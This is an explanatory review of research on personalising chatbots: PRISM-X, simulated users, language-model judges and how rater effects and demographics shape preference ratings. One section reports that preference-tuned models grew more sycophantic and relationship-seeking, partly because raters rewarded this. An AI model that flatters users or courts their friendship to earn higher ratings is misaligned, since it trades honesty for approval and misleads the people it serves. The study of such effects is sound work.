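Knowing the individual would then matter mainly when people ask the same question but want different answers. The ratings support this only weakly. The personalised model had no advantage over the pooled one when participants could talk about anything, and it led by about 2.7 points on controversial subjects, but chance could easily produce a difference this large between the two settings.

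There is also some evidence that the pooled model learned more than a match between topics and tastes. Its advantage over the generic model was about as large in conversations about wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not assigned, as in the others. PRISM-X let everyone write their own prompts. To measure how much prompts reveal, researchers would need many returning raters to judge answers to the same ones.

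### Flattery, friendliness and detail

GPT-5.4 graded the models' conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. Compared with the generic and prompted models, the two tuned models scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences), 0.46 higher for specificity (concrete, tailored content) and 0.11 lower for opinionatedness. Their conversations were also 297 characters longer.

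Participants rewarded most of these changes. With length and the other traits held constant, ratings were 4.88 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.25 points higher for each point of sycophancy, and 1.11 points higher for each point of relationship-seeking.

Multiplying the change in each trait by that trait's link to ratings gives a rough estimate of how much it raised the tuned models' ratings. Specificity accounts for 2.2 points, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. Together they account for about 6 points of the tuned models' average lead of about 7 over the two models without the extra training. By this estimate, sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for a little over a quarter of the lead, and specificity and length for most of the rest. The estimate assumes that the traits caused the ratings, which the experiment can't show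 because it didn't vary the traits separately.

When a participant became more flattering towards a tuned model, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, and a more sycophantic reply tended to precede a slightly more flattering message from the participant. Participants were seldom very flattering, and 90% of their conversations received the lowest possible score for user sycophancy.

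Training did not require information about who the rater was to amplify sycophancy and relationship-seeking. The personalised model scored highest on both traits, but the analysis groups it with the pooled model, and the two models were trained on the same ratings. The experiment was too short to show whether such behaviour harms participants.

### Which methods people accept

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising a model on usefulness, how much control they would keep and how comfortable they would feel. Kirk and colleagues averaged the three answers into a score from 0 to 100. Methods that rely on deliberate input scored 74.2 on average, and methods that infer preferences without it scored 52.5.

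| Method | Type | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Deliberate input | 76 |
| Ratings of responses | Deliberate input | 73 |
| Full chat history | Inferred | 64 |
| Demographics | Inferred | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Inferred | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements, by camera | Inferred | 36 |

The camera and the psychological profile lower the average for inferred methods. Without them it would be about 62, so the gap between deliberate input and the inferences that companies commonly make is closer to 12 points than to 22. These participants had also volunteered twice for studies in which they wrote instructions and rated responses, so they may be unusually comfortable doing both.

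Chat history, which current assistants use for their memory features, scored nearly as high as ratings for usefulness but about 11 points lower for control. Written instructions were the most acceptable method, but the prompted model did worst in the experiment, and half the participants used it with their own instructions included. People's approval of a method is a reason to offer it, but it isn't evidence that the method will produce answers they like.

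### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, description of their values and statement of how a model should behave, and told it to act as that person. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

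Across all participants, the strengths of the four models estimated from the simulated rankings correlated with the human results at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. However, each correlation uses only four points, and the version given real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one.

For individuals, the researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and random ones 0 on average. To estimate the highest agreement they could expect, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by the same person's 0–100 scores.

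The table adds a prediction that Kirk and colleagues did not test, in which everyone ranks the models in the same order (personalised, pooled, generic, prompted). Its values come from how often participants preferred each model to each of the others.

| How the ranking was predicted | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Right favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user with its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
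| The same ranking for everybody | 0.18 | 59% | 31% |
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| The participant's own scores | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

A simulated user that held its own conversations ordered fewer pairs correctly than the single ranking, which ignores individual differences. When it read the participant's real conversations instead, it did only slightly better than that ranking. Detailed profiles therefore gave GPT-4o very little information about how participants' tastes differed.

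Position bias was one cause. When simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of rounds and the model listed last in 7.2%. Human participants only mildly favoured the last position, ranking the model there best in 28.6% of rounds. Because the researchers shuffled the order, the bias averages out over nearly two thousand rounds, though not over one person's four. This helps to explain how the simulation could reproduce the overall result.

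The simulated users also had different conversations. They favoured stock debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people raised abortion, immigration and recent news. On the ten-point scales, simulated users scored 3.4 for sycophancy towards the model and 2.3 for natural writing, while people scored 1.2 and 7.3 respectively. Simulated users often repeated phrases from their profiles. The models gave them more specific and opinionated answers, so the simulation tested behaviour that the real participants would not have seen.

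These results weaken any claim of successful personalisation that rests only on simulated users. Simulated users can show which model is better on average, but the simulation failed for people who differ from the average, whom a personalised model has to suit. Simulated evaluation can also be circular, because a model given the same profile as the simulated user can score well by repeating the profile's phrases. Kirk and colleagues count the original paper on personalised DPO among the studies that relied on simulated evaluation. Wang and colleagues also used simulated users, testing steering vectors on 40 based on LinkedIn.

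GPT-4o with a profile in its prompt is a simple simulator, and researchers have since trained better ones. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to work out a user's state of mind before writing as that user. In one test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and then compared it with replies from three simulators. *HumanLM* received the highest similarity score in 41.4% of comparisons, compared with the third expected by chance. But writing a reply that resembles someone's own is a different task from predicting which of four models they will prefer.

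### Language models as judges

Many studies of personalisation ask a language model to judge which answer suits a user better, without simulating a conversation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared such judges with people at three stages. Language models extracted facts about a user from real chatbot conversations, chose the facts relevant to a new prompt and wrote a response that used them.

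The models made mistakes at every stage. The share of extracted facts that annotators found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for real users' conversations than for synthetic ones. The most common mistake was overgeneralisation, such as concluding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. Another was treating a made-up cover letter as the user's own career history. When choosing relevant facts, models selected 20 to 40% more than people did.

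In the final stage, people judged the personalised response better than a generic one in 45.4% of cases and no better in the other 54.6%, while language-model judges gave personalised responses inflated scores. The human judges were hired annotators rather than the users whose conversations the models had read, so they were guessing what someone else would want. They often disagreed about the extracted facts.

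Many of the extraction errors were easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' decisions and sent the facts it flagged back to the language model for revision. In a test on 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. Predicting how people would rate the final responses was harder. Even the scores from reward models trained on human ratings correlated only modestly with people's ratings.

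Ma and colleagues seem to contradict this, because in their benchmark a language-model judge preferred the same answer as human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. But the judge and the annotators both checked answers against the benchmark's written list of what the user wanted, so the judge did not have to infer anyone's criteria, which language models do poorly.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reaches a similar view of language-model judges in its work on a system that writes personalised research reports. An online study with real users revealed errors that the judges had missed, and the paper concludes that simulated benchmarks are only preliminary tests.

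### Five days with one model

PRISM-X participants saw all four models side by side, which makes small differences easy to notice, whereas ordinary users talk to one assistant at a time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning each participant to one of three chatbots. Participants discussed a different relationship topic with their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One chatbot kept no information between sessions, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long survey. The analysis covers the 992 participants who finished.

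Participants noticed the personalisation, rating the two personalised chatbots 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations higher than the unpersonalised one for knowing them and tailoring responses to them. But they did not find the personalised chatbots more competent, useful, appropriate or likeable, and did not feel closer to them. Ratings of competence, usefulness and closeness rose over the five days in all three groups, so without the unpersonalised chatbot for comparison, the effect of familiarity could easily have been mistaken for an effect of personalisation.

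Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a small benefit. The gap between personalised and pooled training in PRISM-X is about 0.07 in comparable units. Both personalised chatbots also relied on text in the prompt, so the trial did not test fine-tuning. Its result agrees with PRISM-X on prompting, and with an earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues summarise, in which access to past chats did not make a chatbot more appealing.

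Akbulut and colleagues found that, after the first session, participants with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than those with the ordinary one. They suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too early, but acknowledge that the instructions on how to personalise may explain the result. On the first day, the chatbot with memory had no earlier conversation to remember, so it differed from the ordinary one only in these instructions. The effect of the instructions could therefore easily be mistaken for the effect of knowing the person.

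## Why one rating pattern has several possible explanations

People's ratings can differ because of taste, scoring habits, the prompts they chose, or luck. Whether researchers can separate these influences depends on how they collected the data.

### The parts of a rating

Statisticians write a rating as a sum. Suppose rater i scores item j, where an item is one particular response to one particular prompt:

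rating = μ + u_i + v_j + w_ij + e

Restaurant reviews offer a familiar case of each term.

- μ is the overall mean, the average of everybody's reviews of every restaurant.
- u_i is the rater term, or rater intercept. Some people give nearly every restaurant four or five stars, and others rarely go above three.
- v_j is the item term. Some restaurants please almost everyone.
- w_ij is the rater-by-response interaction. Someone who can't stand coriander gives a popular Thai restaurant fewer stars than their usual generosity and its reputation would predict.
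- e is noise. The same person eats the same dish at the same table and gives it four stars one week and three the next.

Now suppose Ruth and Tom score the same two responses out of 100, with no noise.

| | Response A | Response B | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 67 | 73 | 70 |
| Tom | 63 | 37 | 50 |
| Response's average | 65 | 55 | 60 |

The overall mean is 60. Ruth averages 10 points above it and response A averages 5 above it, so without an interaction Ruth would have given A a 75. She gave it 67, so the interaction is −8. Ruth scored A higher than Tom did, but Tom is the one who prefers A, so someone who compared only their scores for A would wrongly conclude that Ruth has the stronger preference for it.

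Group membership is one part of the rater term. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, model safety ratings this way, with a coefficient for each demographic or cultural group and a remainder for each person. If people over 60 score 3 points above average and Ruth is 65, then 3 of her 10 points belong to her age group's coefficient and 7 to her own remainder. Groups can also differ in the interaction, for example if older people like formal answers more than younger people do, but modelling this requires a separate term.

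### Generosity, slider habits and taste

A high rater term has at least two explanations. Ruth may like most answers, or she may like them no more than Tom does but use the upper part of the slider. Lavan and Sutherland (2024) faced this ambiguity in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, where people rated strangers' voices and faces. They counted only the interaction as personal taste.

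Even the interaction can reflect how people use the rating slider. Suppose one person scores two responses 90 and 30, and another scores them 66 and 54. Both average 60 and prefer the first response, but the second person uses a narrower range. The formula has no term for range, so this difference appears as interactions of 12 points.

Kirk and colleagues deal with such rating habits in PRISM by also providing normalised scores, calculated by subtracting each participant's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it can also remove real differences. If one participant happened to receive worse answers than the others, subtracting the mean hides that. If another found all the answers about equally good, dividing by a small standard deviation makes their slight preferences look as strong as anyone's.

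Separating the interaction from noise requires repeated ratings. If Ruth scores A only once, the −8 could reflect her taste or a careless moment. Lavan and Sutherland therefore had about 30 people per characteristic rate each of 84 voices or faces twice, in random order. If a listener scores a voice well above what the other terms predict, the deviation is taste if it recurs the second time and noise if it disappears. For impressions of a speaker's gender, age and health, agreement among listeners accounted for more of the variation than personal taste did. For attractiveness, trustworthiness and competence, the two contributed about equally.

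The session took only five to ten minutes, so some listeners may have remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would make noise look like taste. Most preference datasets, though, have no repeated ratings. The basic model that Saakyan and colleagues fit has no interaction term, so its residual combines personal taste with carelessness.

### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, several raters each score the same items, as Ruth and Tom did. In a nested design, each rater scores items that nobody else scores. *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments* explains that when judges score people in a nested design, a strict judge's strictness affects everyone that judge scores, so it looks like a real difference between them and the people another judge scored.

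Labour economists have the same difficulty with wages. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that a firm may have a high average wage because it pays everyone well or because it employs people who would earn well anywhere. Economists can distinguish these explanations using workers who change jobs, because the same person has then been paid by two firms. If nobody moved directly between two firms, economists can still compare them through a third that exchanged workers with both. But if a firm's staff never leave and it hires nobody new, its wages are consistent with either explanation.

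Raters and items form a network, in which a rater who scores two items links them. Raters can be compared without all scoring every item, as long as a chain of shared items connects them. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of a British medical examination, found that its full set of 142,030 marks was connected, so all the examiners could be compared on one scale of strictness. But the marks from one pair of sittings, analysed alone, split into 19 separate groups. An examiner in one of these groups might look strict only because the candidates there were weaker.

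Saakyan and colleagues looked for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and where they come from, and found eight. They describe four (DICES-990, D3, CREHate and Severity) as crossed, meaning that raters from different groups judged the same items. CulturalFrames, a dataset about generated images, is nested by culture, because raters from each culture judged their own set of images. If one culture's ratings are harsher, its raters may be stricter or its images may be worse. PRISM is nested by individual, so each rater judged a different set of items.

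### What PRISM's scores leave open

Suppose the overall mean in PRISM is 60, one participant's leniency is +10, and three of the responses they scored have item terms of +5, 0 and −5. Their scores are 75, 70 and 65. The scores would be the same if the leniency were +15 and the item terms were 0, −5 and −10. Because PRISM's participants scored only responses to their own prompts, we can add any number to any participant's leniency, subtract it from the item term of every response they scored, and still fit every rating in the dataset equally well. *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models* (2025) gives the general form of this argument for workers and firms in separate parts of a network.

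More ratings of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Statistical software can still estimate the rater variance in PRISM, but only by assuming that, on average, everyone's prompts were equally easy to answer well. That is doubtful when one person asks for recipes and another asks about a war.

PRISM randomly assigned its participants models from the same set of 21, so researchers can compare how well the models did on average across the prompts people wrote. But they can't tell a lenient participant from one whose prompts were easy for all the models.

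Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this problem. We can split the item term into a part that belongs to the prompt, which is the same for every response to it, and a part q for how good the particular response was. Subtracting the score for model B's response from the score for model A's leaves:

score of A − score of B = (q_A − q_B) + (w_A − w_B) + difference in noise

The gap between the two scores no longer reflects the participant's leniency or the difficulty of the prompt, but it still has several possible explanations. Suppose the gap is 20 points in model A's favour. Model A may have written a response that anyone would score 20 points higher. The two responses may have been equally good, and this participant may like A's style 20 points more. Or A's response may have been 35 points better, and the participant may like its style 15 points less. When only one person scores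 these responses, the scores fit a personal preference for model A and a better response from model A on this prompt equally well.

Looking at several of the person's conversations helps only a little. The average participant met about 14 of the 21 models and, judging from PRISM's totals, saw each one about one and a half times in opening turns. People also return to their favourite subjects. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about the subject. Men would then seem to dislike GPT-4, even if women would have scored the same answers just as low.

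A reward model that describes responses by shared features, such as length or warmth, partly solves the problem. The features recur across prompts and raters, so they link conversations that have no response in common. But the model can only account for quality that its features capture. If a participant's favourite language model happened to give accurate answers about their hobby and the features don't measure accuracy, the reward model may attribute the participant's ratings to a taste for something else those answers had in common.

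Kirk and colleagues also searched PRISM for cases where different people had typed almost the same opening prompt. Their strictest search found 154 groups, with fewer than four prompts each on average. The largest were greetings, but one contained 14 people who had asked whether God exists, half of them religious. When the responses were also nearly identical, the highest and lowest scores were 36 points apart on average. They take this as evidence that people's preferences differ even in the same context, which is probably true. But a lenient rater and a strict one would also give the same response different scores, so the 36 points combine leniency, taste and noise. To isolate taste, the same people would have to score at least two of the same responses, as they do in the Community Alignment dataset.

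### Which part matters for choosing a response

A personalised model usually has to choose between responses for one person. Adding 10 points to all of Ruth's scores does not change which response she prefers, so her leniency does not affect training on comparisons.

The item terms affect the choice, but they favour the same response for everyone, and a pooled model can learn them. Only the interaction terms can make one person's best response differ from another's. Response A scores 10 points higher than B on average, but Ruth's interaction is −8 for A and +8 for B. This 16-point difference in B's favour outweighs A's advantage, so B is the better response for her. If the difference had been only 6 points, A would have been the better choice for both raters and personalisation would have changed nothing.

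Many studies of demographic differences compare groups' average ratings, which concern the group's part of the rater term. Averages can differ widely without affecting which of two responses each group prefers. Groups with equal averages can also have opposite preferences. If religious people rate devotional answers 20 points higher than secular answers, and non-religious people do the reverse, both groups may average 60, and a study of averages would find no difference between them.

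Leniency matters when a system applies a threshold instead of making a comparison. A filter that hides comments above a certain level of offensiveness has to predict how offensive a given reader would find each comment, which depends partly on how strict that reader is in general.

Interactions between raters and systems can be larger than the differences between systems that all raters agree on. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of benchmarks for emotional text generation, three annotators rated the output of eight systems. Differences between the systems' average scores had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ when tested against leftover variation in the ratings, but 0.76 when tested against the annotators' disagreements about the systems. All three annotators agreed on which system was better in only 5 of the 28 pairs.

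The second result suggests that three other annotators might rank the systems differently. Large disagreements could still be useful for personalising a model, provided they reflect taste and not just different ways of using the scale.

### The offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN

The POPQUORN dataset shows how an analysis can go wrong when it omits the rater term. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people to match the US population by sex, age and race. Each person scored the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, producing 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. Each comment had nearly nine raters on average, so the design was partly crossed.

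Pei and Jurgens then fitted a regression that predicted each rating from the rater's gender, age, race and education. It allowed some comments to be more offensive than others but had no intercept for each rater. Black raters scored comments 0.184 points higher than Asian raters, the reference group, a highly statistically significant difference. They concluded that Black participants tend to find the same comments more offensive than other racial groups do.

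Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the regression in *Who and What?* and then added rater intercepts. Each arrow in the table points from the version without the intercepts to the version with them.

| Groups compared | Difference in rating | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian raters | 0.183 → 0.187 | 0.045 → 0.160 | 0.00004 → 0.24 |
| Hispanic and Asian raters | −0.406 → −0.397 | 0.078 → 0.279 | below 0.000001 → 0.16 |
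| Raters aged 25-29 and over 65 | −0.300 → −0.297 | 0.045 → 0.159 | below 0.000001 → 0.06 |

Adding rater intercepts hardly changed the estimated differences, but the standard errors grew about three and a half times, and every demographic difference that had been significant stopped being so. The data therefore provided weaker evidence for these differences, but the intercepts did not explain them away.

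The first regression treats 50 ratings by one person as if they came from 50 people. Measuring the same ten residents of a town fifty times each would give their heights very precisely, but would still overestimate the town's average height if those ten were unusually tall. In the same way, a few strict raters in a small group can make the whole group look strict, however many comments they score.

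### The design effect

Statisticians quantify this loss of information with the design effect. Let m be the number of ratings per person, s² the variance of a single rating and ρ the correlation between two ratings by the same person. The variance of that person's average is then:

(s² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual variance of an average of m independent ratings. The bracket is the design effect, which arises because each rating is correlated with the other m − 1. The standard error has to be multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Even a tiny correlation matters when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with a correlation of 0.01 and 100 observations per cluster, the standard error should be about 1.41 times the one from a naive analysis.

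The formula also works backwards. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of Australian general practice, obtains the correlation by subtracting 1 from the design effect and dividing by the cluster size minus 1. In POPQUORN the standard error for Black raters grew by a factor of 0.160/0.045, or about 3.57 before rounding. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 12.8. With 49.8 ratings per person, the correlation is:

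ρ ≈ (12.8 − 1) / (49.8 − 1) ≈ 0.24

Roughly a quarter of the variation left after allowing for the comments comes from some people being stricter than others, and the rest combines interaction and noise. This split is approximate because the formula assumes equal numbers of ratings per person and a simpler model than the actual regression.

At this correlation, 50 ratings by one person are about as informative about their group's average as single ratings by four people. Collecting more from each person would barely help, because even 100 ratings are equivalent to about four people, and the limit is 1/ρ, or about 4.2. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the members of a cluster are identical and measuring more than one of them adds no information.

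### A difference the data cannot establish

A p-value of 0.24 does not show that Black and Asian raters judge offensiveness alike. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with no difference, with Black raters being slightly more lenient, and with a difference more than twice the one Pei and Jurgens reported. The 262 raters are too few to decide between these possibilities. The comparison depends mainly on the Black and Asian raters, and because the sample matches the US population, there are probably only about 50 of them.

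If the true difference is 0.187, a study with the same mix of people would need roughly 1,500 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised p-values and the number of raters needed. For one measure on the DICES dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

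Even if the difference of 0.187 were firmly established, it would be a difference in general strictness, and a developer could not use it to predict which of two comments a particular Black rater would find worse. To model such individual reactions, the regression would need random slopes, which let each rater react more or less strongly to features of the text, such as a slur. Maurer and colleagues left random slopes out of all their models, partly because they would have taken too much computing. Even without random slopes, their main POPQUORN model took more than four days to fit.

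Another result from Pei and Jurgens seems closer to a difference in taste. They averaged each racial group's ratings of each comment and compared the averages with the comments' original offensiveness scores from an earlier dataset called Ruddit. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for both Black and Asian raters. A group's general strictness can't cause this gap, because adding a constant to every rating doesn't change the correlation. Pei and Jurgens suggest that the original raters were probably mostly White.

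But the groups also differed in size. In a sample matched to the US population, a typical comment would have about six White raters and one Black rater, and an average of six ratings contains much less noise than a single rating. Based on the agreement among all raters (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect), a rough estimate is that if every group had exactly the same tastes, averages of six raters would correlate with the original scores at about 0.64, and single ratings at about 0.41. Group size alone could therefore produce most of the gap. A fair comparison would draw the same number of raters from each group for every comment.

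## How much demographics explain, and what that leaves for a new user

A study larger than POPQUORN might well establish that Black raters find comments more offensive on average than Asian raters do. Developers would still have to decide how much they can infer from this about one new user who is Black. Assuming that this person shares the group's average view would be an ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from earlier research, which found that white raters are more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic. This need not be true of every white rater.

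Two groups can clearly differ even when group membership predicts little about any one person. Suppose people's average scores have a standard deviation of 10, and two equally large groups average 61.75 and 58.25. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference of 3.5 points would be about eight times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the groups differ. But if we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the higher-scoring group would have the higher average only 60% of the time. Group membership accounts for about 3% of the variance between people. A larger sample would make us more certain of the 3.5-point difference but wouldn't change the 60%.

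### Eight safety datasets

Saakyan and colleagues looked at both questions in the eight safety datasets they had found. They began with a model with only rater intercepts and item effects, then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. They tested whether the additions significantly improved the fit, and used the fall in rater variance to measure what share of the differences between people's average scores demographics could explain.

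The researchers then added each rater's cultural zone. The zones come from a map by the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Zones group countries by values and history, so the Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone. Where the data allowed, they assigned raters by country of birth or longest residence, since recent immigrants may not have adopted the values of their new country.

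In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement in fit.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Rater variance removed by demographics | Further reduction from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | 8.9%* | none |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | 4.4% | 18.5%* |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot responses | 1,303 | 2.7%* | 1.1%* |
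| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4%* | 6.5%* |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| D3 | Offensiveness | 4,309 | 0.8%* | 4.8%* |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | 5.6%* | 1.1%* |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 1,416 | 1.6%* | 3.2%* |

Demographics mattered in six of the eight datasets, but on average they explained only 5.25% of the rater variance, and 2.73% in PRISM. Nearly all the variation in raters' averages was therefore between people of the same age group, gender and ethnicity.

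D3 and NLPositionality show that whether demographics have a detectable effect is a separate question from how much variance they remove. In D3 the demographic effect is highly significant (p < 0.001) but removes less than 1% of the variance. In NLPositionality demographics remove more than 10%, but the result is not significant. Any extra coefficient removes some variance by fitting chance differences between people, especially when there are few raters, so the 5.25% is probably a little too high. In PRISM, with roughly ten demographic coefficients and 1,303 raters, chance alone would remove nearly 1%.

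The PRISM figure concerns only the scores that participants gave for safety, not how much they liked the responses. The rater intercepts also reflect differences in what people asked about.

Cultural zone added information beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets, though not the same six, and removed another 4.64% of rater variance on average. Half of that average comes from CulturalFrames, whose nested design cannot separate stricter raters from worse images. Without it, the average is 2.7%. In PRISM, the zones predicted ratings but the two value scales on which the map is based did not (p = 0.65 or higher), so the zones there may capture something other than those values.

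### Items that only one culture finds unsafe

Developers have reason not to ignore effects of this size, because a small average difference can hide large differences on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues also divided the map into four quadrants, such as traditional and self-expressive, and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably judge unsafe. In D3, for example, all five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant said a comment expressing disgust at the Roman Catholic Church was harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive one did, so a panel without the first group would have passed the comment as safe.

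About 10% of items were of this kind, averaged over six datasets. The average could not include PRISM and CulturalFrames because of their nested designs. The paper's conclusion describes the figure as 10% of unsafe items, but the calculation uses all items with enough ratings.

The share of items to which exactly one quadrant would object depends heavily on how much certainty is required. It is 10% if the probability must exceed 50%, 8.0% at 60%, 3.4% at 70% and 0.4% at 90%.

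A 50% threshold is weak when few people rate each item. If two of three raters in one quadrant object to an item and none of three in another do, the method gives a probability of 64%, so the item counts at the 50% threshold but not at 70%. Sampling alone can also cause items to be flagged. Suppose 40% of people in every quadrant find a comment unsafe, and five people from each of two quadrants rate it. The method would wrongly flag the comment about 27% of the time. Saakyan and colleagues do not report how many items they would have flagged with raters shuffled between quadrants, so it is unclear how much of the 10% is due to chance.

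Chance is unlikely to explain all of it. DICES-990 has about 52 raters per item, drawn from the United States and India. Its share was 13.1% at the lower threshold and 7.5% at 70%. In 107 of its 130 flagged conversations, only the quadrant containing the Indian raters objected. Random error would have divided the objections more evenly. But raters in India might be stricter in general, which would push many borderline conversations past the halfway mark in India but not in the United States. A modest difference in strictness can change many decisions for a filter that uses a threshold.

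This is a good argument for recruiting raters from many cultures, as the paper recommends. It gives less support for predicting what one person will think, except on the few items where a group is nearly unanimous. Language models are not yet a good substitute for the missing raters. The researchers tested how well four models predicted each quadrant's verdict, and on D3 the models did not consistently beat a rule that called every item unsafe.

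### Recognising a person by their profile

Models often predict ratings better when given the rater's demographics, which is puzzling if demographics explain so little. Two studies led by Orlikowski suggest that these models mainly learn to recognise individual raters.

The earlier study, from 2023, used 111,780 judgements of toxicity by 5,002 people. Its baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each rater. Orlikowski and colleagues then added a layer for each demographic group, shared by all its members. As a control, they built the same model with raters shuffled between groups, because extra layers can improve a model even if the groups are meaningless.

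The real groups did not significantly improve on either the baseline or the shuffled groups. For men, the baseline scored 68.0, the model with real gender groups 67.7 and the model with shuffled groups 67.6, on a 0–100 accuracy measure that weights toxic and non-toxic comments equally. However, the baseline had already learned from an average of about 17 judgements per person. The experiment therefore shows that demographics add little to a person's own record, but it did not test whether they help with a new user who has no record.

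Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested that case in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict 147,297 individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment by 2,614 people in the United States. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

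The researchers split the data in two ways. One split tested the model on new texts rated by people who were in the training data, and the other tested it on raters who were not.

| Added to the text | Known raters, new texts | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Some improvement | Almost none |
| ID number | Much larger improvement | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the ID number | Almost none |

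An ID number is useless for a new rater because the model has learned nothing about that number. But if the model had learned how age or education affects judgements, that knowledge should have carried over to new raters, and it hardly did.

A further comparison suggests that the model had instead learned to use demographics to identify individual raters. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her early sixties with a doctorate, those four attributes identify her as well as an ID number would, and the model can use them to recall her rating habits. Many raters might be white men in their thirties with college degrees, so those attributes would not identify any one of them. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore compared raters who had unique combinations of attributes with raters who had the most common ones. Including demographics greatly improved predictions for the unique profiles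 but did not consistently improve them for the common ones.

A model of this kind would work badly for a new user. If she matched the woman with the doctorate, it would predict that she shares that woman's quirks. Inferring from one member of a group to another is even less justified than inferring from the group's average.

The evidence does not prove that demographics are useless for new raters. All the raters were American, and nearly all the experiments used one model. If demographics account for only a few per cent of the differences between people, an experiment with a few hundred or even a thousand raters could easily miss their effect. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a conflicting 2023 result from Fleisig and colleagues, in which adding demographics to the text improved predictions and adding ID numbers made them worse. They suggest that the dataset or the type of model may determine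 which kind of information helps.

### Studies that find group effects useful

The largest study of group differences in preferences for chatbots is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. The authors work at Prolific, which supplied the participants. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each chose a topic, talked to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns, and picked the better one or declared a tie.

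Age made the most difference to how the models ranked. Among the 28 models tested, a model's rank within an age group differed from its rank in the whole population by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

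These are differences in which model people prefer, so they are more directly relevant to personalisation than differences in average strictness. But ranks can exaggerate them. If model A beats model B in 55% of comparisons by younger people and 45% of comparisons by older people, the models' order reverses between the groups, yet someone who guessed each person's choice from their age would be right only 55% of the time. Many of the lower-ranked models in HUMAINE were statistically indistinguishable, so small differences in preference could move them several places.

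The study cannot show how much people of the same age differ. Its statistical model represents the advantage of A over B for a given participant as:

advantage = (θ_A − θ_B) + (d_A − d_B) / √3

Here θ is a model's overall strength, and d is the sum of its adjustments for the participant's age, ethnic and political groups. The formula has no term for the individual, and could hardly have one, because the dataset contains only slightly more comparisons than participants. Petrova and colleagues have good evidence that a leaderboard based on young people's votes would mislead older users, but none on how well age predicts what a particular older user wants. Participants chose their own topics, so part of the difference between age groups may come from what each group asked about.

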